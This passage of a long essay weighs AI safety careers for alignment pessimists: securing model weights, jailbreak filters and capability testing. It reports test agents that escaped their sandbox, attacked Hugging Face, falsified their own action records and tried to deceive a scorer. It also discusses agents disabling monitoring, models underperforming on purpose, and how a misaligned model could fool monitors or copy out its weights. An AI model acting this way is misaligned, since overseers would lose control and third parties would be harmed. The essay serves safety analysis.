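No frontier lab has stopped in this way, so nobody has seen whether a thief would carry on. The thief would need many chips to train something stronger, and a halt that controlled chips might prevent that even after a theft. But a halt would make stolen weights valuable for longer. At the moment, a stolen model is out of date within months because somebody releases a better one. If development stopped, the best existing models would stay the best for years, and SL3 would be poor protection against spies who had that long to steal them.

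In 2022 Ladish and Lennart Heim, a researcher in AI governance, argued that good security would also help before a halt, by reducing the competitive pressure on developers and making it harder for careless groups to build advanced AI. A company that expects a rival to steal its work has little reason to slow down, because the rival could take the model and keep developing it. With better security, the company could use some of its lead to be more careful. The argument assumes that the company would want to do this, which it might not.

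80,000 Hours argues that a treaty would also require security. Each government would need to check that the other side was training nothing forbidden, and to know that models built before the treaty would stay where they were. A government could stop training and still break the halt by accident if its best model leaked to a country outside the agreement. Inspections would add another risk, because an inspector with full access to a data centre could copy the data stored there.

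Engineers are working on ways to check compliance without revealing as much. A chip could use a secret key, stored in tamper-resistant hardware, to prove its identity and location to a registry. Chaver reports that the Trump administration's AI plan included a think tank's proposal for verifying chip locations, and that Nvidia later developed location verification as a feature. Showing where a chip is is much easier than showing what a hostile government is doing with it. No country has yet verified a halt in another country's AI development.

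A final reason to protect weights is that a misaligned model that copied its own weights to outside computers would be very hard to shut down. Many of the defences against spies would also make this copying harder. If three employees have to approve a transfer, for example, the model has to deceive or persuade all three. Software that monitors a company's network for odd behaviour might catch an intruder or a misbehaving model.

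There is now evidence of the danger, but less evidence that the defences would work. *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes how OpenAI's models got out of a test environment in July 2026 and attacked another company. Ladish thinks a physically isolated system might contain a model 50% better at hacking than the best human. He sees no comparable defence against a superhumanly persuasive model, because researchers have to read what it writes.

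Chaver considers it a reasonable objection that a truly superintelligent system would get past any defence. If so, weight security can contain models only for a limited period, and its value depends on whether a halt comes during that period. A model can also do a lot of damage without escaping if the company uses it to design its successor.

### Whether better security could make things worse

Peter Jordan's *Hot Take* questions whether well-protected labs are good for the world. He imagines a world where anyone can steal any model. Nobody could profit or gain a military advantage by training one, so only a philanthropist would pay for it. If theft were impossible, whoever built superhuman AI first could dominate everyone else, which would give companies and states a strong incentive to race. Each improvement in security moves the real world a little closer to this second case.

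Jordan admits that the argument has trouble with the facts. States could almost certainly steal from the leading labs when he wrote, yet OpenAI had just raised $40 billion. A little arithmetic shows why. Let C be the cost of a model, V the income it would bring if nobody stole it, and q the share of that income lost to theft. Training the model pays as long as

(1 − q) × V > C

If V is five times C, thieves have to destroy more than 80% of the income before the company gives up. That is unlikely, because the company can sell its model before anyone steals it. Ladish also expects that OpenAI would survive such a theft and train the next model, which the thieves would lack the engineers to match. One reader of Ladish and Heim's essay pointed out that film studios spend hundreds of millions of dollars on files that are easy to copy. Investors bought Anthropic's shares in November 2026 after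 its filing had disclosed the threat of espionage.

The argument works better for governments. A state that wants to dominate its rivals gains little from a model that they steal a week later. If a lab reached SL5, its government might start to believe it could win outright and become less interested in a treaty. Moving a lab from SL2 to SL3 has no such effect, because it keeps out criminals but not states. So Jordan's worry applies mainly to the level of security a halt would need. A pessimist who wants a halt has to accept some of this risk, unless SL5 can be prepared without encouraging anyone to race first. Jordan also leaves out misuse, and says that people who mainly worry about it have a much stronger case for security.

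Another reader of the 2022 essay suggested that spying can be useful. A government that learns its rival is far behind may feel less pressure to cut corners, and spies can report treaty breaches. The same reader still expected better security to do more good than harm. Spying eases the pressure only if the rival is behind, and a Chinese agent inside an American lab in 2026 would probably report that the Americans were ahead. A spy watching for treaty breaches can find out that a company is secretly training a new model without copying the weights. But very strict secrecy would hide the training too, which is a reason to have inspections in place before labs become that secretive.

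Theft may also matter little, because researchers learn most of what they know from published work. This objection was strong in 2022, when labs described their methods in detailed papers. Ladish replied at the time that labs were becoming more secretive and would continue to. Companies now keep some results secret for good reason. In December 2026 the US National Security Agency warned that undisclosed discoveries by AI companies threatened widely used encryption. A spy could do great harm by photographing notes on such discoveries, even without stealing the weights.

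Open-weight models are the more serious form of the objection today. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* (2026) cites researchers who say that China's use of open-weight models is narrowing the gap with the United States. If anyone can download a model a few months behind the best, a thief who steals the best one gains only those months. Protecting weights before a halt therefore gains less time than it seems to. If a halt also stopped new open-weight releases, the gap would stop closing and the thief's gain would be permanent.

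A rival can also copy much of what a model can do without access to its weights, using a method called distillation. The rival sends the model a very large number of questions and trains its own model to give similar answers. The copy may not have the original's safeguards. US security agencies said in September 2026 that six Chinese companies had distilled Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok on a large scale, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026).

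Better data centre security doesn't prevent distillation, because rivals collect the model's answers through the company's own product. The staff who look for suspicious accounts are the ones who can stop it. But a rival can distil only a model it can query, so weight security remains the main protection for models that a lab keeps to itself. In a halt, those would presumably include the most dangerous models. An engineer who spends years protecting the weights of a model that the company sells to everyone achieves less, because rivals can still distil it.

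Chaver mentions two further dangers, a concentration of power and a pre-emptive strike. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and two co-authors, proposes that rival powers deter each other from racing to superintelligence by threatening to sabotage each other's projects. The danger of a pre-emptive strike is a problem for this plan. Hackers who can steal a model can often damage it too, and if a lab shuts them out, a frightened rival can only use missiles or attack before the defences are finished.

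The danger is plausible, but its size is hard to estimate. Even a very secure data centre needs electricity and cooling, and a rival could cut those off without getting near the weights. Sabotage is also an unreliable way to stop AI if others can steal the model first and continue elsewhere. Still, someone who trusts deterrence by sabotage more than a treaty should be less keen on SL5.

### What one more engineer can add

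Ladish's career shows how much the value of a security job can change. In 2022 he and Ben Mann were Anthropic's entire security team, and both worked on it part-time. Ladish was also trying to recruit people to the field, and remembers it as a nervous time.

The essay Ladish wrote with Heim that year explains most clearly why someone with his views would do the job. They expected states to target any company that seemed close to human-level AI, as soon as those states understood the stakes. Such a company depends on a lot of software and hardware that it didn't make, and each piece gives attackers another way in. They thought defending it would take an extraordinary effort, and that companies should start early because security is hard to add later. When readers doubted that any company could keep out a major power, Ladish said the question was open and worth answering, since many alignment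 plans would fail if nobody could protect the systems. A pessimist who has already given up on those plans can still accept the rest of the argument.

Ladish left Anthropic in 2022. When he gave his talk in early 2024, the team had a few dozen people and was about to double. He praised their work but said that companies were not on track, mainly because of their incentives. RAND's report suggested that some of the research needed for SL5 could take five years, and Ladish guessed that reaching SL5 would cost about a third of a company's budget. A company that spent that much would fall behind one that didn't. He expected most labs to reach SL3 for commercial reasons, and perhaps a few to reach SL4.

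He proposed a partnership with government, though he was uneasy about giving any government exclusive control of such a technology. Intelligence agencies have the best attackers, so they can test whether a lab's defences would stop a real attack. They are also allowed to investigate job applicants more thoroughly than companies are. Others have since reached similar conclusions. Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, reports that Rosen wants the government to share classified threat assessments with the labs. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, says the labs should be required to do more.

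If Ladish is right about incentives, a lab will pay for defences against criminals regardless of who takes the job, and another applicant could probably build them. A pessimist about alignment would add more by working on what the company has an incentive to put off, such as isolating its research systems, protecting source code and planning for SL5. Few people do this kind of work. Chaver estimates that about 120 people, in and outside the labs, have made significant progress on protecting AI infrastructure from catastrophic misuse or loss of control, and that their combined effort equals 40 to 60 full-time jobs.

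The applicant should ask whether the company has given the team a budget for protecting model weights, and whether it would require researchers to accept the inconvenience. Even if the answer to both is yes, a data centre planned now might not reach SL5 until 2028 or 2029. The work will have come too late if someone builds uncontrollable AI before then, but it would still be needed if AI development were halted first.

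## Preventing misuse of released models

Securing a model's weights doesn't stop a terrorist from opening an account and asking the model for help. Misuse prevention staff try to make sure the model gives the terrorist nothing useful but still answers ordinary questions.

People working to prevent misuse first have to decide which uses to block. Dave Orr, who had just left Google DeepMind to lead Anthropic's Safeguards team, described why this is difficult in a 2025 hiring post, *come work on dangerous capability mitigations at Anthropic*. A security tester checking a client's network may ask a model for the same help as a criminal breaking into a network, and many students have innocent reasons to ask about dangerous germs. The team therefore considers the request together with the model's answer and what it knows about the account.

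Filters called classifiers then apply these decisions to every conversation. They are smaller AI systems that read a conversation as it happens and can stop the main model from answering. Staff also train the main model to refuse dangerous requests. Some misuse is visible only across many requests, so Anthropic now keeps all traffic on its strongest models for 30 days to help staff find it. Enforcement analysts decide what to do about the accounts responsible.

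### What the filters stop and what they cost

A jailbreak is a way of getting a model to answer a request that its safeguards should have blocked. Most work for one narrow kind of request, but safeguards staff worry most about universal jailbreaks, which work for a whole class of requests.

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the company's first filters of this kind. A prototype withstood thousands of hours of attempts by human testers to find a universal jailbreak, but it refused too many harmless requests and used a lot of computing power. A revised version refused only an extra 0.38% of harmless requests. The security company NeuralTrust (2026) reports that 86% of jailbreak attempts succeeded without filters and 4.4% succeeded with them. The revised filters still raised computing costs by 23.7%, according to Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers*.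 When Anthropic offered the public a reward for beating them, somebody found a universal jailbreak.

The next version needs much less extra computing, about 1%. *Constitutional Classifiers++* explains where most of the saving comes from. A lightweight filter checks every exchange and passes only the suspicious ones to a second filter, which uses more computing and evaluates each answer in the context of the whole conversation. Some of the filters are probes, which check the main model's internal activity for signs of danger. The system refuses 0.05% of requests in real traffic.

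Even at that rate, most of the requests a filter stops are probably harmless, because dangerous requests are rare. Suppose one request in a million is dangerous and the filter catches all of them. It would stop about 5,000 out of ten million requests, and only ten of those would be dangerous. Labs still hire analysts partly to work out which ten. Nobody knows how many real attackers get past the filters, because those who succeed don't report it.

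### Mythos and Fable

In 2026 the filters had to prevent misuse of a much more dangerous model, Mythos. From April, Anthropic gave access only to selected defenders, so they could find and fix flaws in important software. About 150 organisations received the preview, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly* (2026). In the month before the public release, Anthropic moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on safeguards.

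On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, which is the same underlying model as the new Mythos 5 but with more filters. When a filter detects a request about hacking, biology or chemistry, a weaker model called Opus 4.8 answers instead. Axios reported in *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) that Opus 4.8 can't reason well enough to complete the riskiest requests. An Anthropic manager told Fortune (*Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public*, 2026) that the company was releasing Fable because it had more confidence in these safeguards, so the filters were in effect a condition of selling the model.

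Anthropic reported that Fable's filters activated in fewer than 5% of sessions. That figure isn't comparable with the 0.05% above, because it counts sessions and includes harmful requests as well as harmless ones. But Fable's filters clearly interrupt people more than the company's older ones, which blocked a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. Fable's cover most of biology and chemistry and a good deal of ordinary security work. Anthropic blocks many requests that it thinks are probably harmless, so that someone who gets slightly past the filters still gets nothing dangerous.

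Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak for Fable, although the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short trial. Anthropic doubts that anyone can rule such jailbreaks out. It hopes to make them so slow and expensive that it notices attackers before they do much harm.

Three days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to keep foreigners from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Amazon researchers had got Fable to identify several software flaws and show how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic had no quick way to check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everybody. Stan (2026) reported in *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that the company called the order disproportionate.

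Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company then trained another filter, which blocks the technique from Amazon's report in over 99% of cases but interrupts more harmless coding work than before. The 99% figure does not cover other jailbreaks. The government lifted its controls on 30 June, and Fable was back the next day.

Anthropic also gave the task from Amazon's report to other models. Many weaker models found the same flaws, and every model Anthropic tried could produce the demonstration, including Kimi K2.7, from a Chinese family of open-weight models. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. But if it is right, the government took a product off the market for giving help that anyone could have got from a free, downloadable model.

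### The argument under the hiring post

A commenter on Orr's post had made much the same point a year earlier, saying that most people who could do the Safeguards job could do something better, such as working on misalignment. The commenter considered misuse the smaller danger and thought the companies were closer to solving it, or at least to solving it with few resources.

The part about the burden has held up fairly well. The extra computing fell from 23.7% to 1% within about a year. Fable is a partial exception, because releasing a more dangerous model required Anthropic to annoy many more of its users.

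The comparison with misalignment matters less to someone who expects alignment to fail, because even an enormous danger is a poor thing to work on if nothing one person does will reduce it. Someone who has given up on alignment research could reasonably prefer a smaller problem that people know how to solve. They would still have to compare it with working for a halt, which the commenter didn't discuss.

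The commenter's most damaging argument was that filters on one company's service don't prevent most misuse. An attacker can use a rival's service, a stolen model, or an open-weight model, and nobody can force a filter on someone who runs a model on their own computer. The commenter estimated that the best open-weight models are 6 to 12 months behind the frontier.

Events in the autumn of 2026 mostly support this. On 22 September, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers were issuing patches at a record rate, but that no comparable rise in attacks had appeared. Two months later, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said it had seen "a marked rise" since September. Much of the attention was on ARTEX, a free program that lets a language model carry out most stages of a break-in with little human help. Its developer said it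 was for authorised security testing and withdrew it in October, but copies had already spread widely. *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* (Greig, 2026) reports that both criminals and states use it.

The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) reports that some attackers went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours, and that others stole about 67,000 people's personal information from South Korean financial institutions. By early November, researchers had found more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels exposed on the internet, and the real number is probably much higher.

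ARTEX can run on Claude or GPT, but Chinese models were the most common on the attackers' own installations, especially DeepSeek's Flash models. The FBI attributes this to the models' ability, low price and lack of guardrails when a user presents the task as security testing. Filters on Claude and GPT did nothing to stop attacks that ran on DeepSeek. They may have pushed some attackers towards a weaker model, but that model was still good enough for the attacks. Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the NCSC found the attackers were exploiting nothing new, and that ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly everything it saw.

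If attackers favor DeepSeek partly because it doesn't refuse, then refusals by other models still have some effect on what attackers can use. The NCSC also blamed people who illegally resell access to commercial models. Filters only partly address this, but staff who watch for suspicious accounts can shut down the resellers' accounts. So account investigators may have had the most to contribute to misuse prevention in the autumn of 2026.

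### How much time the filters gain

If open-weight models trail the frontier by g months, a filter can keep a new ability away from most attackers for about g months. After that, they can download an open-weight model that has it.

Nobody seems to have measured the gap g well. The commenter's estimate of 6 to 12 months is from 2025, and the gap also depends on the task. Kimi was not behind on the flaws in Amazon's report. But Anthropic says Mythos 5 is better than any other model at finding and exploiting flaws, so the gap could still be several months on the hardest tasks.

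How much those months help depends on how defenders use them. In software, defenders can use them well. The organisations with early access to Mythos could look for flaws in their own systems before attackers had a comparable model, and later models can't exploit flaws that have already been fixed. Biology is harder, because vaccines and better monitoring for new diseases take more than six months to put in place. A filter on biological questions may prevent a terrible attack this year, but the danger returns when an open-weight model catches up, unless somebody has used the time to prepare.

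Orr has since argued that many open-weight developers keep up by distilling the leading models. A developer who depends on this can stay five months behind the leaders for years without being able to match them alone. If the leaders paused, such followers would slow down too. Orr admits that a pause might also force them to learn to do the difficult research themselves and become real competitors.

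If Orr is right, a few careful companies could slow down at least some of the others for a while by halting, contrary to the common objection that they would achieve nothing. Fable's filters also screen for distillation attempts, so misuse staff can make g a little longer.

### Whether one company's work helps at the others

The commenter added that most misuse through commercial services would involve other companies' models, where Anthropic's work probably wouldn't help. Discoveries about misalignment, however, might make several companies safer.

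Orr replied that he fully supported alignment work, but that safeguards at one company could lead others to improve theirs through a "race to the top", in which companies try to match each other's safety measures. He said Anthropic had "meaningfully influenced" him while he was at Google DeepMind. When another reader asked whether Anthropic would keep publishing its safeguards research, he said it certainly planned to.

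One man's recollection, offered while he was recruiting, is weak evidence, but Anthropic's later actions are stronger evidence. It published the methods behind its second set of filters so other companies can copy them. After the government's order in June, it began drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft scale rates jailbreaks by how far they take an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they help with, how much effort they take to use, and how easily others could find them. If companies and governments had agreed on such a scale by June, they might have settled the argument over Fable quickly, because they disagreed about how far the jailbreak took an attacker beyond existing tools.

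So the commenter was probably too pessimistic about the large American companies, but most of the trouble in the autumn came from elsewhere. Even if every company that sells access to a model adopted Anthropic's filters, anyone could still download an open-weight model and run it without them. Preventing that requires someone to persuade developers not to release dangerous weights, or governments to forbid it, which isn't part of a filter engineer's job.

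### When the best argument for the job is alignment

Another commenter defended the job for a different reason, saying the main case for working on safeguards was "transfer to misalignment risk". Methods for catching dangerous users might also help catch dangerous models, and the work might help with the politics too. The commenter had no firm view of how much would transfer, but thought it could plausibly be about as much as from fairly thoughtful work on Anthropic's alignment science team, particularly if the person aimed for transfer.

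The same commenter advised people worried about misalignment to choose the alignment science team by default, unless they were unusually suited to safeguards work or had found an especially promising project there. On this view, safeguards work is worth doing mainly because it resembles alignment research, which weakens the case for it as a job whose value doesn't depend on alignment. Neither Orr nor the second commenter argued that stopping misuse was the best work for someone who feared losing control of AI.

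The argument still partly holds, because some safeguards against misuse can also help contain a misaligned model. A filter that checks a model's output for signs of a weapon could also check for signs that the model is trying to copy its weights or switch off its monitoring. Anthropic told its Safeguards Research Team from the start to develop monitoring for both misuse and misalignment. This kind of monitor can work even if the model is misaligned, as long as the model can't fool it.

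It is unclear how long that will remain true. The testers who spent 1,700 hours attacking Anthropic's second set of filters were people trying to get a mostly cooperative model to misbehave. A misaligned model would itself be the attacker, and it might know how the monitor worked and be cleverer than the testers and the monitor combined. The filters' good record against people is therefore weak evidence about superhuman models, so monitoring has the same time limit as physical isolation.

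The political part of the transfer may last longer. When the government lifted its order, Anthropic promised officials earlier access to its most powerful new models so that they could test the models and the safeguards before release. Officials who already test models for misuse, and who have once switched a model off, will find it easier to do so for another reason. One more filter engineer probably wouldn't contribute much to that, though someone who works directly with government testers might.

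### Lives saved, and the effect on a halt

Without any transfer to alignment, the plainest reason to do the work is that it may save lives before anyone builds superhuman AI. A rough estimate of how many is

lives saved = T × r × D × s × m

- T is the number of years left.
- r is the yearly chance of an AI-assisted attack that kills D people.
- s is the chance that the attacker would need this particular company's models.
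- m is the share of such attacks that one extra worker would prevent.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose there are five years left, with a 1% chance each year of an attack that kills a million people. If s is 10% and one worker prevents a thousandth of such attacks, the expected number of lives saved is five.

The first commenter is in effect arguing that s is small. The autumn's attacks suggest that it is close to zero for ordinary hacking. It should be larger for biological weapons, because an attacker with little training would need a lot of help and might not get it from a weaker model. Anthropic found that Mythos-class models, without special training, beat specialised protein models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the outer shell of a virus used in gene therapy. If the best models are also ahead in the parts of biology relevant to weapons, filters on those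 models matter more. Someone who wants to save lives in the meantime should therefore try to work on biology.

Preventing misuse could also make a halt easier to achieve. A halt would need governments to cooperate for years, which would be harder during an engineered pandemic or after attacks on their power grids. It would also need some trust between the United States and China. Constantin (2026) reports in *China-linked hackers used Artex to breach CIA and FBI systems* that in December US officials linked ARTEX to break-ins at both agencies by hackers with ties to China. Such incidents don't help negotiations. But if the hackers used a Chinese model, as most ARTEX users seem to, no filter at an American company could have stopped them.

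Once a halt was in place, the filters would become more valuable. People would presumably go on using existing models. If no new open-weight models caught up, a filter could keep a dangerous ability away from the public for as long as the halt lasted. Attackers would have years to look for jailbreaks, but the company could keep fixing them during that time.

Some people who want a halt to AI development think only a disaster will persuade governments. If they are right, a worker who prevents attacks might also prevent the event that would bring about a halt. That would be a terrible reason to let an attack happen, and it is probably bad strategy too. If terrorists used a chatbot to carry out an attack, governments would most likely demand better filters or restrict the strongest models to people they trusted. Neither would stop a company from building an AI system that nobody could control.

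In June, the American government issued an order against Fable because of one report, with no known victims. The order lasted 18 days and ended after Anthropic's staff produced a better filter. That was good work by the usual standards of the job. For someone who wants governments to stop AI development, it is also a problem, because a government that worries only about misuse has less reason to step in each time the filters improve.

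## Testing models for dangerous capabilities

A government that wanted to stop AI development, rather than just demand better filters, would need evidence that the models themselves were becoming too capable. Capability testers produce much of that evidence, and their results don't depend on any theory of how to align a model.

A halt also needs a trigger that more than one country accepts. The United States and China are unlikely to stop just because some researchers are worried, but they might agree in advance to stop when any model passes a particular test, if both could check the result.

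### From a threat model to a decision

Testers start with a threat model, which describes how somebody could cause a disaster and what currently prevents it. Anthropic uses two for chemical and biological weapons. In CB-1, someone with a basic technical background makes a known weapon, and the obstacle is a lack of know-how. In CB-2, a well-funded team develops a new weapon, and the obstacle is that very few people have the expertise. *CB Threat Models* says a model reaches CB-2 only if it performs like a world-leading expert or a top research team.

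The testers can't ask volunteers to make a new pathogen, so they then choose tasks that stand in for the dangerous work. Specialists question the model about each stage of a weapon's development. In other trials, people write a plan with the model's help and experts grade the plan. Some tasks are automated, so a computer can mark thousands of answers.

The next step is elicitation, which means getting the model's best performance. Testers often remove the filters and supply tools and extra computing power, because a model that refuses or runs out of time looks safer than it is. Finally, the company compares the results with a threshold and decides whether to release the model and with what safeguards.

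One success is enough to prove that a model can do something, but failures prove much less. If a model fails all of n independent attempts, its true success rate p could still be as high as the value that satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

at the usual 95% confidence. That is roughly 3/n. After 16 failures the true rate could still be 17%, and getting the limit down to 1% takes about 300 failures. Few labs could find enough specialists to grade 300 weapon plans.

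### Mythos 5.2 and new biological weapons

Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026 with a system card, the document in which a lab publishes its tests of a new model. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the card's main results on CB-2 in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Participants worked with the model on a scenario involving either bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria and not people, or rare-earth elements. Both scenarios were presumably harmless stand-ins for weapons work.

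Thirteen of the 16 people in the bacteriophage scenario said they couldn't have finished within 16 hours without the model, as did 14 of the 16 in the rare-earth scenario. Graders estimated that reproducing the reports without it would have taken 15 working days. The estimate for Opus 5.5, which Anthropic had tested in September, was 8.4 days. If a working day is eight hours and the participants used all 16 hours, they worked about seven times faster than they would have without the model.

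Those numbers suggest that the model helped a great deal, but no report so far had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, even though a team of bacteriophage experts submitted the best one. The model cited literature that was only loosely relevant and overestimated how new a small variation was. Anthropic decided that the model had not reached CB-2 and released it to everyone as Fable 5.2, with strong biology and hacking filters. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that approved organisations could apply for the less restricted Mythos 5.2.

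Mowshowitz agrees with the decision but asks what score would have changed it, and whether 5 out of 10 for feasibility would have been enough. Anthropic can make a sensible judgment without fixing that number in advance, but two rival governments could hardly base a treaty on such a judgment. Mowshowitz also doubts that this method would give warning of the first model to overcome these failings.

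Anthropic's judgments about dangerous capabilities had been getting harder for months. In June, it called its decision on Mythos 5 "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models, and thought the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers if its safeguards were removed. In September, it held the same view of Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty".

In *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, outside reviewers also agreed with the September decision but found the evidence thin. Fewer than ten experts may have taken part, and only three gave feedback on chemical weapons. The reviewers estimated that the human competitors in an automated test of RNA design had two to ten times the model's resources, so the model's score may have been too low. They were most concerned that Anthropic had disclosed no outside check of its biology and chemistry evidence, although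 outsiders had examined the model for other risks. With so few experts involved, one more good tester could noticeably improve the evidence.

### Whether tests can still tell models apart

METR's best-known measure of capability is the 50% time horizon. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026) gives the example of Claude Opus 4.5, whose horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes means it completes about half of the software tasks that would take a skilled person that long.

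The measure becomes unreliable when a model can do nearly everything in the test. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (March 2026) that the estimate for Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. If a treaty had set its limit at 24 hours, nobody could have said whether Opus 4.6 was over it.

METR responded with longer and more open-ended tasks. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that capabilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly but also getting harder to measure. The new tasks revealed weaknesses. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful.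 Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. So tests can still distinguish models from experts on work that requires judgment, but someone also has to judge the answers.

Making the tests longer is expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* considers 50 new tasks of 32 hours each, with two people attempting every task for comparison. That takes 50 × 2 × 32 = 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost over a million dollars. A frontier lab can afford this, but it can't make the specialists work faster. If the length of the tasks models can complete doubles every four months, doubling the length of the test tasks keeps the test useful for only about four more months.

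The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than any single estimate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but the horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. This makes it harder to set a trigger for government action, because a trigger is normally a particular level. Governments could agree to act on the speed of progress instead, but they would then be acting on a forecast.

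Tests may also exaggerate what models can do in ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates of how long a task models can complete, based on METR's measure, with data from inside two companies. At an 80% success rate, the estimated task lengths are 33 times those in OpenAI's data and 41 times those in Google's. This gap is a good reason to distrust forecasts that AI will soon replace whole research teams. It is less reassuring about hacking, because an attacker can see immediately whether a break-in has worked and needs to succeed only once.

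### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems. The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks in which a model must break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden code as proof. OpenAI (2026) ran it without the filters on its customers' models, to measure the most the models could do. The main model involved was an internal prototype that the company never intended to release.

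OpenAI's models had never correctly answered 198 of the tasks, and some were impossible, but the agents (copies of a model, each working on a task) rarely gave up. OpenAI had intended them to work separately and without internet access. But according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data.

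OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. The agents also gained administrator control over a group of OpenAI's own research computers. OpenAI first thought the agents wanted the test answers. METR, which investigated with the nonprofit Redwood Research, concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the scoring worked. The agents already had a way to get the codes but thought the scorer would disqualify them for cheating. OpenAI's version of the test did not check for cheating, so the attack would not have helped them.

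OpenAI missed several warnings. In late May, one of its teams had seen agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission, but the people who handled a related security problem on 5 July didn't understand what was happening. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, three days before OpenAI's own security alert led staff to the agents. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company was unaware of the hacking while it was happening. OpenAI had software that reads models' reasoning for signs of trouble, but it wasn't running on this test. The company thinks the software's current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

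No criminal or customer was involved, so the testing itself caused the harm. Someone considering a job as a capability tester should treat containment as part of the work. A tester who had removed the impossible tasks, or refused to run the test without monitoring, might have prevented the attack. Few people in the field get a chance to do something so clearly useful, and preventing the attack would have been useful whether or not alignment is possible.

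OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, on the latest models it meant to release. It moved staff to security and alignment work. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 26 August, but OpenAI began training a more powerful model two days later. Anthropic also took steps to pause training.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, accuses the company of misleading the public and knowingly developing advanced models without the necessary safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He wants a judge to declare OpenAI a public nuisance, order it to change its practices and make it give up any profits from them. He calls the Hugging Face hack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues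 OpenAI over hacking risks*). OpenAI replied that the case targets a problem faced by "every major AI lab" (The Straits Times, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*).

The Hugging Face attack got far more attention than a high score on ExploitGym would have, because it had a victim and anyone could understand it. A high score would not have led to a lawsuit. One of the investigators wrote in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that the attack was a major warning shot and might be the last. But the response was modest for anyone hoping for a halt. OpenAI resumed work within weeks, and it could satisfy most of California's demands by improving its safeguards and public statements while continuing to build stronger models.

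The investigation was also less independent than a government would need. Three investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI, which chose the period they could examine and could remove non-public information from their report. METR said OpenAI had removed nothing important to the report's conclusions beyond what the text indicated. But METR also admitted that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future had affected some decisions about drafting and redactions. One reader, commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, wanted investigators to have the access and independence of the US agency that investigates plane crashes.

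### Whether models behave differently when tested

The July agents guessed how the scorer worked and tried to deceive it. In about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated, they falsified small parts of the record of their own actions, so a tester who relies on such a record may not see what happened.

Cheating of this kind makes a model look better at its task, but the greater danger is that a model performs badly on purpose to avoid being restricted. A capability test is independent of alignment only if the model does its best, and a misaligned model might not. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) concluded from an AI review of GPT-5's reasoning that deliberate underperformance was unlikely, though it found many cases of cheating.

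That was over a year ago, with a much weaker model, and the method works only if the written reasoning accurately reflects the model's actual reasoning. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists two relevant limitations: models may know they are being evaluated more often than the company believes, and their hidden abilities may be stronger than it believes. According to Boone, OpenAI reported in October 2026 that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring.

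Models' behaviour also depends on the setting. OpenAI found that its models could become over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym when given the instructions and software OpenAI uses for ChatGPT. This doesn't show that the models were less able to carry out such attacks.

A pessimist can trust an alarming test result more than a reassuring one, because a model can hide an ability it has but can't display one it lacks. Even a model that breaks into another company to cheat on a test has still shown that it can carry out such a break-in. As models get better at hiding what they can do, testers will still be able to give evidence for a halt, but will find it harder to assure anyone that a model is safe.

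### What companies do with a worrying result

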